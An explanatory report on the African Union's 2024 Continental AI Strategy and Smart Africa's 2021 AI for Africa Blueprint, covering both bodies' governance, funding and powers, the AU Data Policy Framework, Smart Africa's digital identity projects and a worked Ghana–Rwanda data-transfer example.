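# Smart Africa and the African Union's Continental AI Strategy

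## What are the African Union and Smart Africa, and what power does each have over AI policy?

The African Union (AU), based in Addis Ababa, is the intergovernmental organisation of all 55 African member states. Smart Africa, based in Kigali, is a smaller alliance of African governments, companies and international organisations that work on digital development. Smart Africa published an AI for Africa Blueprint in 2021, and the AU followed with a Continental AI Strategy in 2024. Most African governments belong to both bodies. A ministry drafting a national AI policy therefore has two continental documents to consult, and a donor funding African AI has two secretariats seeking its money, so it matters what each body can get governments to do.

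### How the African Union makes policy

AU technology policy usually starts as a draft by the Commission, the Union's secretariat. The draft then goes to the Specialized Technical Committee on Communication and ICT (information and communication technology), where national experts meet first, followed by the ministers responsible for ICT. The Executive Council, also made up of ministers, ranks above the committee, and the Assembly of heads of state and government ranks above the Council.

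The African Union's *Report of the 4th Ordinary Session of the STC* (2022) illustrates this process through one committee session. Experts met online on 25 and 26 October 2021 and ministers on 27 October. Thirty-seven member states took part, and the ministers skipped the opening ceremony to concentrate on reaching a quorum. They praised the Commission for the draft of what became the AU Data Policy Framework and gave member states a month to send in comments, so that the higher organs could adopt the text. The committee's report then went to the Executive Council for its session of January and February 2022. The problems the experts raised included a shortage of money to carry out the AU's existing Digital Transformation Strategy and the lack of a system for monitoring whether states were carrying it out.

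The AI strategy followed the same approval process. More than 130 ministers and experts endorsed it unanimously at an online meeting from 11 to 13 June 2024, according to the African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024). Despite that title, the ministers' committee could only pass the text on to the Executive Council, which adopted it in Accra on 18–19 July. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) gives the adoption date and includes the Commission's thanks to UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, for technical support.

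After the Council approves a text, the Commission coordinates the work that follows. For AI, it must also write a five-year implementation plan and find money. The AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, runs projects in member states. As part of its work on the Malabo Convention, the AU's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, it assessed the cybersecurity of ten countries and published a report on each. Financial Afrik reported that AUDA-NEPAD has also signed a memorandum with Meta, the owner of Facebook, to support the AU's digital, data and AI plans.

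The AU also carries out much of its policy through the regional economic communities, sub-regional blocs such as ECOWAS in West Africa and SADC in the south. Their involvement is uneven. Officials from five of them contributed to the AI strategy, but only one bloc, the Economic Community of Central African States, attended the October 2021 committee session.

### How Smart Africa works

Smart Africa began at a summit that Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, hosted in Kigali in October 2013. The heads of state there approved the Smart Africa Manifesto, which pledged in five principles to put ICT at the centre of national development, widen access to broadband, make government more accountable through technology, give priority to the private sector and use ICT for sustainable development. The alliance was meant to carry out this pledge. Those attending included the presidents of Burkina Faso,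 Gabon, South Sudan, Kenya and Mali, and the AU Commission joined the ministers' discussion of the Manifesto (African Union, 2013). In January 2016 Rwanda signed the host country agreement that created the Kigali secretariat. The alliance then had 11 member states (Smart Africa, 2016).

When the French development agency, AFD, gave Smart Africa's secretariat a grant in April 2021, it described the secretariat as a non-governmental organisation registered in Kigali. In November 2021, Smart Africa (2021) produced a founding treaty, the Agreement Establishing the Smart Africa Alliance, which would make the alliance a multilateral organisation with legal personality. The treaty enters into force once five member states have ratified or adopted it.

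Reports differ on how many countries have ratified the Agreement. Rwanda's parliament did so on 20 April 2023. Business Times' *Rwanda ratifies Smart Africa Alliance agreement* reports that 20 countries had already ratified it at a Smart Africa board meeting on 10 November 2021. But that is the date on the Agreement itself, and states ratify treaties at home under their own constitutions, so the 20 were more likely governments that approved the text at the meeting. Rwanda's ICT minister, Paula Ingabire, told TechAfrica News (2023) that May that about five countries had ratified it. Five is enough to bring the treaty into force, but it is a small part of the alliance, which had just admitted Eswatini as its 37th member, as The Guardian Nigeria reported. Existing members could keep their rights for up to a year after entry into force while they completed their own accession. It is unclear how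 many have completed it since.

This is worth remembering when reading the membership figures, which also vary with the source and the date:

- 41 countries in December 2024, in Agence Europe's *European Commission concludes an "administrative arrangement" with 'Smart Africa'*.
- 39 in Techpoint Africa's *Smart Africa launches Africa AI Council to drive the continent's AI ambitions*, which covers an announcement of February 2025 and probably relies on an old number.
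- 42 in March 2026, in Smart Africa's *Request for Expression of Interest* (2026).

The best current figure is 42, against the AU's 55, which leaves 13 African states outside.

#### Who sits and who votes

Smart Africa's highest body is its board, which sets political direction, approves the yearly action plan and budget, and appoints the director general, currently Lacina Koné. Its members are the heads of state and government of the member countries, the AU commissioner for digital affairs, the secretary-general of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications) and one representative of each company in "Platinum", the top tier of private membership. Only the member states can vote at board level. Kagame was already chair in 2014, when the African Telecommunication Union's *Draft New Resolution on Implementation of Smart Africa Manifesto* (2014) listed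 the first board, and he still held the post in November 2025.

The steering committee, one level below the board, brings together the ICT ministers, the same AU and ITU officials, and companies from the Platinum and Gold tiers. It prepares the board's agenda, reviews the action plan and budget before the board does, and recommends new flagship projects, each of which one member state volunteers to lead for the rest (South Africa led the AI blueprint). Under the Smart Africa Agreement, each member state and each Platinum company has one vote on this committee, and decisions are made by simple majority. A telecoms supplier in the Platinum tier therefore has the same formal weight as a government in deciding what reaches the heads of state. The heads of state can still reject a proposal, and because the alliance has some 40 governments, the companies could win a vote on their own only if there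 were many of them or many ministers were absent.

Member governments could plausibly be absent from a meeting. The African Union's *AU Commission Hosts SMART Africa Board & Steering Committee* (2018) lists eight governments and seven companies, including Microsoft, Intel and Ericsson, at a steering committee and board meeting in Addis Ababa in February 2018, before the present voting rules. MyJoyOnline reported that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, joined as a Platinum member and as the alliance's ICT adviser. In an interview with the University of Oxford, Thelma Quaye of Smart Africa presented the arrangement as a strength because it puts companies in the same room as ministers and presidents and helps align their interests with the alliance's agenda.

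Day to day, the secretariat runs projects, raises funds, organises conferences and helps governments with their national programmes. Its newest AI venture is the AI Leaders Collective, a group it launched with the Digital Impact Alliance on 1 December 2026, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026).

#### Where the money comes from

The fullest account of Smart Africa's finances dates from when the alliance had 24 member states. Hamadoun Touré, then its outgoing executive director, gave it to the Rwandan newspaper The New Times for *How Smart Africa secured operational budget*. He had started in January 2016 with nothing, and could pay staff only after the first Platinum company paid its fee that May. States paid no fee until 2017, when he persuaded them to accept a minimum of $50,000 a year, arguing that "when people are not paying, they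 do not value it much". Platinum companies paid about $200,000, Gold $100,000, Silver $50,000 and start-ups $5,000. Touré expected up to $4.5 million a year from states and companies together. If each of the 24 states had paid only the minimum, they would have supplied $1.2 million, a little over a quarter of that total.

Membership fees alone evidently do not cover what Smart Africa wants to do, and donors now add grants for particular programmes. The World Bank's *Financing Agreement* for a West African digital integration programme is a contract directly with the Smart Africa Alliance, which shows that a major lender accepts it as a legal counterpart. The EU signed a grant agreement with the alliance on 3 December 2024 (European Commission, *Global Gateway*, 2024). The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, says in its *Global Gateway* notice that the money comes from the EU and Germany and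 is for work on data governance. In March 2026 the secretariat advertised for consultants to help it set up and raise money for special purpose vehicles (separate legal entities for individual projects).

### The formal ties between the two

The AU Commission and the ITU are Smart Africa's two permanent members, and in practice the AU's Commissioner for Infrastructure and Energy holds the AU's seat on the board. allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025) lists the commissioner on the board with the ITU's secretary-general and 42 heads of state. Lerato Mataboge was commissioner in February 2026. Her predecessor, Amani Abou-Zeid, led the preparation of the Continental AI Strategy and had earlier co-chaired Smart Africa's steering committee, so for some years one person was involved in the digital programmes of both organisations.

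The seat gives the commissioner little formal power. On the board, the commissioner may speak but not vote. On the steering committee, states and Platinum companies hold the votes, and the commissioner could break a tie only while serving as one of the two co-chairs, who take turns holding the casting vote.

The link in the other direction is weaker still. Smart Africa was one of several African and international organisations listed as attending the AU ministers' session of October 2021, along with the Pan African Postal Union. Smart Africa staff member Olivier Gakwaya is among the several dozen contributors the Commission thanks in the AI strategy. Under Smart Africa's treaty, the AU, its specialised institutions and its regional blocs are all partners within the alliance, but the AU's minutes record Smart Africa only as an outside organisation attending the session.

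The closest the AU has come to defining Smart Africa's status is one paragraph of an Assembly decision from January 2014. The African Union's *Decision on the Report of Heads of State and Government Orientation Committee* (2014) endorsed "the key outcomes" of the Kigali summit, naming the Manifesto and the alliance as its "implementation framework". The decision responded to a report on NEPAD, the development programme that later gave AUDA-NEPAD its name, and most of its roughly twenty paragraphs are about infrastructure, farming and partnerships.

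That is real political backing, and Smart Africa cites it in the preamble to its treaty. But the Assembly did not make the alliance an AU organ or agency, give it a budget, or require it to report back. Four years later, the AU's press office described Smart Africa as an initiative within the Presidential Infrastructure Champion Initiative, a scheme in which individual presidents sponsor large projects. That description appeared in a note to editors, which is weak evidence of legal status, and the 2014 decision discusses the scheme in neighbouring paragraphs without placing Smart Africa under it. No later AU decision or memorandum defining the relationship has been found. The AU has no evident power to instruct Smart Africa and does not appear to have given it a mandate to act on the AU's behalf.

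### What binds a government, and what binds a company

An AU treaty binds the states that ratify it. After the Assembly adopts the text, governments sign it, and each country then ratifies it through its own procedures and deposits the paperwork with the Union. The status list for the African Union's *Agreement Establishing the African Continental Free Trade Area* (2023) shows that by September 2023, five and a half years after adoption, 54 of the 55 member states had signed and 47 had ratified. Somalia, South Sudan and Sudan had signed on the first day but still had not ratified. That treaty had strong momentum, whereas the Malabo Convention, which the Assembly adopted in June 2014, did not come into force until June 2023.

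The Continental AI Strategy provides "guidance to African countries", as the Commission describes it. It is not a treaty, so states do not ratify it. In the foreword, Abou-Zeid urged governments to speed up its "domestication", the AU's word for turning a continental policy into national law, strategy or institutions. A parliament could do this by passing an AI act along the lines of the Strategy. Governments have no legal obligation to domesticate either the Strategy or the AU Data Policy Framework.

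Smart Africa has limited power over its members, even though its founding text is a treaty in which they promise to carry out the board's decisions in good faith. Under that treaty, the Smart Africa Agreement, member states keep their national sovereignty over how the decisions of the board, the steering committee and the council of ministers apply to them, and the alliance may not interfere in matters that fall essentially within their domestic jurisdiction. It can penalise a member with a formal warning or by limiting its voting or access to funding, and a state that falls two years behind on its fees loses its vote. The treaty creates an organisation with governing bodies and membership fees, and ratifying it does not commit a country to the AI for Africa Blueprint.

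Neither body can regulate an AI developer directly. The AU's Pan-African Parliament has only advisory powers and cannot make binding laws, according to CoinGeek's *GSMA, Pan-African Parliament partner to promote digitalization*. Smart Africa comes closest to enforcement through its council of African regulators, which is supposed to ensure that policies approved by the ICT ministers are applied. But the treaty classes the council as an advisory organ, and its members are national telecoms authorities, so any order to a company would have to rest on powers that a regulator already has in its own country. For example, a firm that sells a discriminatory credit-scoring model in Nairobi would be subject to Kenyan law, enforced by Kenyan authorities.

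The continental bodies sign agreements with the large developers. On 17 February 2026, Mataboge signed a memorandum with Google on behalf of the AU Commission, covering AI and digital capacity (African Union, 2026). Smart Africa admits technology companies as paying members.

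## What does the Continental AI Strategy ask for, and how does it compare with Smart Africa's Blueprint?

The Continental AI Strategy took about five years to go from a ministers' request to an adopted text, though most of the visible work took place in the last eight months. In 2019 the AU's ICT ministers met in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, and asked for a working group on AI to study a common African position, a continent-wide training framework and a think tank that would recommend projects. The AU's documents differ on who was asked to set up the group. The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (May 2024) names the Commission, while the final text names the member states. The group was evidently set up, because the final text credits eleven of its members.

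In November 2023 the ministers approved a conceptual framework, an outline of what a strategy should contain. The Executive Council endorsed it and told the Commission to speed up. The Commission held online consultations in April 2024 on four topics (benefits, risks and ethics, capabilities, and cooperation) and had a full draft in May. The ministers approved the draft in June and the Executive Council did so in July, so governments had only about two months between a full draft and final adoption. According to the African Union's press release, the ministers also told the AU at their June meeting to organise a continental AI summit.

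UNESCO contributed more to the Strategy than the final text suggests. The May draft acknowledges its financial support as well as its technical help. The contributors include five UNESCO staff and one person from Smart Africa, Olivier Gakwaya. The Strategy presents UNESCO's ethics recommendation, impact assessment method and media literacy courses as tools for governments.

### What changed between May and July

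Under the May draft, an "African Alliance on AI", a political bloc of senior representatives from governments, regional communities and AU organs, would have led Africa's side in global AI talks. The African Union's final text, two months later, gives that role to the Commission, which also oversees the coordination mechanism that replaced the Alliance. A planned regional AI observatory became an advisory board. The final text also adds a "Call for Action" that divides tasks among the Commission, member states, companies and donors.

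The African Union's drafters had also recommended "effective regulatory systems" for AI surveillance, particularly where it hampers human rights defenders. The final text still lists illegal surveillance as a risk but drops the recommendation. It also leaves out a leadership academy for women and young people working in AI, and its summary no longer includes "ethnic minorities" in the list of groups that AI might harm. A proposal for visa-free travel for people with AI skills became a general promise to make their movement easier. Neither version contains a reason for these changes. The surveillance clause would have applied mostly to governments' own police and security services, so some governments may have wanted it removed.

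### Focus areas and actions

The Strategy's summary names five focus areas, and fourteen of its fifteen action areas fit under them:

- Benefits: AI in public services, in priority sectors such as farming, health and education, in private companies, and in start-ups.
- Capabilities: datasets and computing power, skills, research, and media and information literacy.
- Risks: ethical principles, and technical standards for safety and security.
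- Investment: more public and private money for AI.
- Cooperation: among African states, in global AI governance, and with partners outside Africa.

The remaining action area is governance and regulation, which the body of the text treats as a sixth focus area.

The Continental AI Strategy mainly asks governments to write national AI strategies. When the Executive Council adopted it, six countries had a stand-alone national strategy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. It also asks governments to train specialists and keep them in Africa, find domestic funding and write rules for advanced AI systems. The Commission is to write the implementation plan and conduct African-led research on AI's short-, medium- and long-term risks.

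#### The tiers of governance

The Strategy divides AI governance among national, regional and continental levels, with most of the legal work at the national level. Under the Strategy, governments should start with their existing laws, including those on data protection, consumer rights, competition and cybersecurity. They should then look for gaps, write a national strategy after public consultation, assess the effects of AI systems and keep funding research.

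Suppose a public hospital wants to buy software that reads chest X-rays. The government would first apply its existing data protection law, then check whether its medical regulator has the power to approve AI as a medical device, one of the gaps the drafters had in mind. The hospital would buy the software under public procurement standards for AI and assess its likely effects on patients. Once the software was in use, a public register would list whom it affects, what incidents have occurred and how to complain. An independent national body would check compliance and give injured patients a way to seek redress.

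The upper tiers would mostly help governments do this, through model laws, technical assistance and exchanges of experience. One proposal would go beyond such help by having a regional ethics board review research groups' applications to develop novel, large-scale AI systems.

#### Safety and security

The safety section starts from a definition that most engineers would call cybersecurity. A safe system is one that intruders cannot get into and that does not leak data, and whose operators find and contain any breach quickly. The African Union then borrows a wider list of threats from a British government paper on generative AI:

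- digital threats, such as fraud, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse images;
- threats to politics and society, such as fake media that erode trust in elections and government;
- physical threats, as AI enters critical infrastructure and weapons.

It adds a warning that an AI system could wrongly predict a conflict. One side would then raise its military readiness and the other would respond, until the false prediction helped to cause a real war.

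The remedies mainly aim to build expertise. The AU would set up an expert group on peace and security, designate a centre of excellence on AI safety and hold an annual conference. Governments would update their cybersecurity strategies and strengthen child protection laws. The section does not cover testing general-purpose models before release, or AI systems that escape their operators' control. Elsewhere the Strategy gives the Commission the lead in global debates about "existential risks of AI", but sets out no programme of work. It also leaves out the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), although Lesotho's minister, Nthati Moorosi, who chaired the ministerial committee's bureau, asked the world at the June meeting to consider African needs when tackling it.

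#### The timetable

After preparations in 2024, phase 1 runs through 2025 and 2026. During this phase, the AU and its members should start all the activities, create governance frameworks, write national strategies, train staff and raise money. A review follows in 2027, and phase 2, which covers the core projects, runs from 2028 to 2030. Most individual actions have no deadlines of their own. One exception is a pair of forums on financing responsible AI. The May draft scheduled them for early 2025 and 2027, but the final text allows any time between 2025 and 2030.

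### What the Blueprint recommends

Smart Africa's *Artificial Intelligence for Africa Blueprint* (Sedola, Pescino and Greene, 2021) came out three years before the Strategy, and before ChatGPT. It was written mainly for governments starting or revising a national AI strategy. Sedola, Pescino and Greene all worked for GFA Consulting. South Africa led the project, Germany's development ministry supported it, and the German development agency GIZ worked on it with the Smart Africa secretariat. The eight editors came from the South African government, the University of Johannesburg, GIZ and Smart Africa. Contributors included Intel, Microsoft and the AU.

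Sedola and colleagues thought it unwise to prescribe one AI policy for every African country, so they offered five themes for each government to adapt:

- Human capital: teach coding and mathematics from primary school, retrain workers and build a network of African centres of excellence.
- From lab to market: link start-up incubators to universities, fund joint research with industry and have public agencies buy some of the first products.
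- Networking: bring companies, researchers and investors together, and send more Africans to the committees that write technical standards.
- Infrastructure: extend electricity and broadband, open up government data and share computing power.
- Regulation: update laws on data and competition, and write ethical guidelines.

The second theme addresses a very large funding gap. According to figures cited by Sedola and colleagues, American start-ups raised more venture capital in one morning in 2017 ($155 million) than southern African start-ups raised that whole year ($77 million).

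The Blueprint is cautious about regulation. It recommends legislating only when a specific problem has appeared that neither the market nor "soft law" can solve. Soft law means codes of conduct, professional guidelines and technical standards, which a government cannot directly enforce. The Blueprint identifies a clear need for hard law in intellectual property, accountability and unfair competition. For much of the rest, it recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test a product under a regulator's supervision, and government purchasing rules that reward ethical products.

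For the whole continent, they proposed common data protection rules, joint investment funds and a shared cloud platform built from countries' own computing centres.

### How the two compare

| | African Union's Strategy | Sedola and colleagues' Blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A common AI policy for the continent | A guide to writing national AI strategies |
| Audience | AU bodies, 55 governments, regional blocs, companies and donors | African governments |
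| Risk and rights | Human rights, gender, culture, jobs, elections and military AI | Privacy, bias and ethics, with a preference for soft law |
| Data | National policies in line with the AU Data Policy Framework | Open data and incentives for companies to share |
| Money | No total; African money first, then donors | No total; joint funds, tax breaks and donors |
| Institutions | National oversight bodies and continental boards | Centres of excellence, advisory councils and a shared cloud |
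| Deadlines | 2025–2030, with a review in 2027 | None |

The Strategy's biggest addition is its treatment of harm. It ties AI policy to the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, and it covers the loss of indigenous knowledge, the dominance of English in generative AI, and war. It also says that people wronged by an AI system should have an independent body to turn to. The Blueprint discusses discrimination too, but it leaves each country to work out its own ethical framework.

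The Continental AI Strategy is also more cautious about jobs than Smart Africa's Blueprint. The Blueprint repeats a World Economic Forum forecast that automation would displace 75 million jobs worldwide by 2022 while 133 million new ones emerged. The Strategy says that AI's actual effect on African employment is not yet well understood.

The Blueprint is more useful than the Strategy to an official who has to start work immediately. It describes what other governments have tried, such as Mauritius's sandbox and Britain's ten principles for buying AI. It also names working projects. The Rwandan start-up Digital Umuganda collects recordings of Kinyarwanda speech that anyone can use to build voice software, and in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, an app that tells farmers when to sow raised average yields by 30%. An agriculture ministry could copy that app, whereas the actions in the Strategy's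 chapter on farming are to designate centres of excellence, support member states and raise awareness. Some of the Blueprint's examples don't transfer well, though. Its education cases include an automated teaching assistant for an online master's degree in the United States, which is not much help to a rural school without reliable power.

### How much of the Blueprint is in the Strategy?

Smart Africa's name appears in three places in the African Union's final text: Gakwaya's credit, a bullet in a survey of earlier African work, and the footnote to that bullet. The bullet, which was already in the May draft, lists the Blueprint's five themes in one sentence. Smart Africa has no named role in the chapter on implementation.

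However, a name search understates how much the Strategy draws on the Blueprint. Several sentences in the Strategy match the Blueprint almost word for word, including those on start-up incubators, on coding in primary schools and on "resource-efficient formats, such as e-learning". The sentence on incubators was even closer to the Blueprint in the May draft, before later edits.

The AU's drafters probably took these passages from the Blueprint, since the Strategy cites it and Gakwaya was one of its editors, though both teams may have used an older text. The acknowledgements do not show what Gakwaya contributed to the Strategy, and the AU could also have influenced the Blueprint, to which it had contributed. The matching passages cover skills, start-ups and infrastructure. The two documents differ on regulation, where the Strategy proposes independent oversight bodies and the Blueprint relies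 on soft law.

### Weak points of the Strategy

The Strategy does not estimate its own cost. The African Union's May draft included a sentence on cost, with "ZZZ million" as a placeholder, but the final version omits it. The Strategy calls for African governments and companies to supply most of the money, yet it describes current private finance from within Africa as "insignificant". Its figures suggest that much investment is needed: Africa has 1.8% of the world's large data centres, and existing ones meet about a tenth of the continent's demand.

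Ministers endorsed the Continental AI Strategy without knowing what it would cost, less than three years after AU experts had complained that there was too little money for the previous digital strategy. The Continental AI Strategy leaves the costing to later documents, including a financing strategy. That is reasonable for a policy text, because any total for 55 countries with such different needs would have been close to a guess.

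The Strategy is also very broad. Its chapters contain more than 100 separate actions, some of which overlap (the education chapter includes checks on AI tools for schools twice). A small ICT ministry could not do a quarter of them by 2030. The best argument for this breadth is that countries can choose the actions they need. Mauritius and South Sudan do not need the same things, and the AU promises to adapt its support to each country. The Strategy also names agriculture, health and education as the top three sectors. But it doesn't tell a ministry with five staff what to do first, and it has no minimum list for countries with few resources.

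Enforcement is the hardest of these problems to fix. A government that ignores the Strategy faces no penalty, and many of the actions begin with "support", "promote" or "raise awareness", which makes failure hard to detect. A binding treaty might not have been better, because the Malabo Convention took nine years to enter into force and AI would have changed greatly in that time. National parliaments can act faster, and their laws would bind companies as well as ministries. The AU also plans an African AI readiness index and a public dashboard of progress. These could embarrass slow governments if the AU publishes results for each country and governments report their own data honestly.

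## How does the AU Data Policy Framework apply to AI, and what does Smart Africa do about data?

Whether a developer can train an AI system on African data depends more on data law than on AI policy. Data law determines who may collect the data, who may reuse it and whether it may leave the country. The AU's guidance on these questions is older than its AI strategy. The AU Executive Council endorsed the *AU Data Policy Framework* (2022) in decision EX.CL/Dec.1144(XL) at its session of 2–3 February 2022. The AU released the framework that July, according to *The African Union's Data Policy Framework* by King'ori, Quee and Dorwart.

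The German agency GIZ and the think tank Research ICT Africa gave money and technical help. The acknowledgements credit about two dozen contributors, including Aretha Mare and Jan Krewer of Smart Africa and others from development banks, UN bodies and regulators, but don't show who wrote which parts.

### What the framework recommends

The framework's main distinction is between personal data, which concern an identifiable person, and non-personal data, such as rainfall records. Data protection rules cover personal data, while the rules for non-personal data depend on how a government categorizes them. The African Union suggests sorting data by risk, with separate treatment for sensitive material such as children's data, for security-classified files and for information already in the public domain. It wants national regulators to make publishing guidelines on these categories one of their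 first tasks, because companies need to know which data a rule covers before they can comply with it.

Each country should also have a data protection authority with its own funding, independence from government and penalties large enough to deter violations. The authority would enforce a list of principles, two of which matter a great deal for AI training. The principle of purpose specification and use limitation requires an organisation to state why it is collecting personal data and to use the data only for that purpose. Minimisation requires it to collect no more than it needs. AI developers, however, tend to want as much data as possible for uses they haven't thought of yet.

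The AU Data Policy Framework recommends keeping data restrictions clear and limited, so that they do not obstruct low-risk processing that may become central to training AI. It also warns that automated decisions can discriminate when datasets leave people out, and that better mathematics and faster computers may make it possible to identify people in data once considered anonymous.

The advice on public data is to use open standards from the start. A ministry that records crop prices in a machine-readable format can publish them later at little cost and still keep some files closed.

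#### Moving data across borders

The African Union describes three ways to govern personal data that leave a country. In an open regime, such as that of the United States, companies mostly follow voluntary standards. A conditional regime, such as the EU's, allows transfers once safeguards are in place. In a limited regime, such as China's or Russia's, the government must approve transfers and may require companies to store data in the country (data localisation).

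The framework leaves the choice to each country, but its recommendations are closest to the conditional model, which combines minimum standards of protection, reciprocity between countries, and localisation only for specific kinds of data after weighing costs and benefits. The case against blanket localisation is mostly practical. Some countries don't have enough data centres to hold everything, and keeping duplicate copies is expensive for local firms. Storing all data in one country can also make the data more vulnerable to attack, and encryption and access controls improve security more than the server's location does.

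At a forum in December 2024, Thelma Quaye of Smart Africa called for a balance between data localisation and cross-border flows, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #14 Data Without Borders*. Souhila Amazouz, who coordinated the AU team behind the framework, mentioned plans for regional data centres, which would suit governments that want their data stored nearby but can't afford a national facility.

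### What exists by late 2026

The framework also has a list of jobs for the AU Commission and regional bodies. Three of them would directly affect an AI developer who needs data from another country:

- **A cross-border data flows mechanism.** It would help data move between member states while allowing for their different laws and levels of readiness. A draft exists.
- **A common scheme for categorising and sharing data.** Governments would use the same labels for the same levels of privacy and security. A draft exists.
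- **A body to oversee transfers of personal data within Africa.** It would work with the existing network of African data protection authorities and check that transfers comply with national law. There is no sign of it yet. The network itself is active, and Tech & Biz News NG covered its 2026 conference in Abidjan, where regulators discussed how to cooperate on enforcement.

The two drafts took almost four years. The Commission presented them and a continental open data strategy to experts from member states and regional blocs at a workshop in Addis Ababa on 1–4 December 2025, according to Panafrican News Agency's *AU begins talks on cross-border continental data sharing regulations*. Germany and the EU supported the workshop. Its purpose was "validation", which in AU practice means that experts agree on a text before the policy organs consider adopting it.

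The next obvious opportunity to endorse the two drafts was the ICT ministers' meeting in Libreville, Gabon, in late October 2026. UNECA, the UN's Economic Commission for Africa, reported that the ministers wanted faster work on digital infrastructure. *África demanda acelerar implementación de compromisos digitales* (Romero Rams, 2026) reported that Commissioner Mataboge called for cooperation on data governance, digital identity and payments. Neither account mentions a decision on the drafts. The ministers may have endorsed them anyway, but the Executive Council would still have to act, so it is safest to treat both texts as drafts.

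Narrower agreements are at a similar stage. AU member states have validated a health data framework, but it still has to go through the AU's policy process, according to allAfrica's *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (2026). AllAfrica's *Afrique Centrale* (2026) reported that the Economic Community of Central African States held a workshop in Brazzaville on 19–20 October to validate common rules for its eleven members, including rules for cross-border data transfers. UNECA has since announced that the bloc validated them.

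### How the AI strategy uses the framework

The Continental AI Strategy relies on the Data Policy Framework rather than creating separate data rules for AI. It calls for national data strategies within the framework, regional data pools, and a regional instrument for AI data transfers in line with the framework and the Malabo Convention.

The African Union attributes some of the bias in AI systems to training data that come mostly from developed countries. One African country may have too few recordings of a minority language, or too few scans of a rare disease, to train a good model, but several countries might have enough if they pooled their data. They can't pool much until they agree on which records are sensitive and who may export them, which the two unadopted drafts are supposed to settle. One aim of the open data strategy is to make public data available for AI.

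### Smart Africa's data projects

Smart Africa has concentrated on digital identity and on training officials. Its largest data project, the Smart Africa Trust Alliance (SATA), grew out of a digital identity blueprint that Benin led in 2020. Under this plan, countries keep their own identity systems and recognise one another's with help from a trusted certification authority, and no government has to buy a particular technology.

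Ghana, Gabon, Guinea, Rwanda, Tunisia and Zimbabwe signed the SATA declaration at Smart Africa's 2023 summit. Biometric Update's *African countries reach data, digital ID interoperability deal to foster growth* (2023) calls the six countries the foundation members. Benin, which led the blueprint, was not among them. Oyini Mbouna's *From Fragmentation to Trust* (2025), a slide presentation for Smart Africa, counts endorsements from ICT ministers of 16 African countries, the AU, the ITU and Estonia.

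SATA has the clearest link to the AU framework. The African Union described SATA's approach favourably in a box in the 2022 text. Oyini Mbouna's slides present SATA as "built on" the AU's data policy, the EU's electronic identity rules and the digital trade protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA). The slides don't specify which provisions SATA applies, so they are better evidence of intent than of compliance.

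The Smart Africa Digital Xchange (SADX), which some reports call the Smart Africa Data Exchange, is supposed to put SATA into practice in Benin, Ghana and Rwanda. SATA is also its connection to the AU framework. With a working exchange, a bank in Accra could check a Beninese trader's identity electronically instead of using a photocopied card. Smart Africa unveiled SADX in November 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Major AI, DPI initiatives to support Africa single digital market unveiled*. In December, Tech Africa News (2025) reported a partnership with Ascend Digital Solutions to run the pilot, which had not yet started. A year later, no results have been published, including any count of identity checks or list of services that use the exchange.

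The Africa Data Leadership Initiative is older and much simpler. UNECA, Smart Africa and Future State launched it on 6 October 2020 as a network for policymakers, consumer advocates and companies to learn from one another, as described in UNECA's *ECA, Smart Africa & Future State launch Africa Data Leadership Initiative* (2020). The Digital Impact Alliance is now the third partner. In April 2023 the network held a workshop on data protection institutions in Victoria Falls, Zimbabwe, according to UNECA's *The African Data Leadership Initiative Hosts Peer Learning Workshop on Data Protection* (2023).

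The Initiative has since worked with groups of four countries at a time. The Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum #74 Balancing Innovation and Protection in Africa's Data Economy* (2025) lists Sierra Leone, Uganda, The Gambia and Zambia for 2024, then Ghana, Ethiopia, Somalia and Rwanda for 2025. The next group is to focus on the AfCFTA protocol. The Initiative cites the AU Data Policy Framework as one of the efforts that could turn Africa into a common digital market. So far it has produced workshops and contacts between officials. These may well improve national laws, but it is hard to trace any particular law to them.

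### An illustrative transfer from Ghana to Rwanda

In a hypothetical case, an agricultural agency in Ghana holds 50,000 photographs of diseased cassava leaves, each stored with the farmer's name, phone number and plot coordinates. A start-up in Rwanda wants to use the photographs to train an app that diagnoses the disease.

The agency starts by classifying its data. A photograph of a leaf is normally non-personal, but the name and phone number are personal, and so are the coordinates if they point to one family's field. The start-up doesn't need to know whose cassava is sick, so the agency could delete the names and numbers, replace the coordinates with a district, and check the photographs for faces and hidden location tags. If nobody can then link a photograph to a farmer, most of the legal difficulty disappears.

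The case is harder if the start-up wants to phone farmers later to ask whether its diagnoses were right. Personal data would then have to cross the border, so Ghana's 2012 data protection act and Rwanda's 2021 data protection law would both matter. Both countries have also ratified the Malabo Convention, Rwanda in 2019 according to Digital Watch's *Zambia ratifies AU Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection*. In Ghana, the agency would have to ask whether farmers who sent in photographs to get advice had agreed to help a foreign company build a product. They probably had not, so the agency would need their consent or some other lawful basis for the new use. In Rwanda, the start-up would have to keep the data secure and use them only for the agreed purpose.

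The agency also needs a legal ground for sending the data abroad. The usual ground is that the receiving country gives "adequate" protection, as generally judged by the sending country's authority. If Ghana's authority had made no such finding about Rwanda, the agency could instead use a contract that binds the start-up to agreed safeguards. This is workable for one dataset but becomes slow and expensive for a start-up that wants cassava pictures from ten countries.

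A continental mechanism would help here. With common categories, both sides would label the farmers' records the same way. With an agreed test of adequacy, the start-up could meet one set of conditions instead of ten. An oversight body could help when a regulator in one country received a complaint about a company in another. The agency could still refuse, and the two parties would still have to agree on the price and on who owns the trained model.

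SADX would help less here, because it could confirm a farmer's identity but not whether the agency may export his records.

### Fifty-five regimes, or a few willing states?

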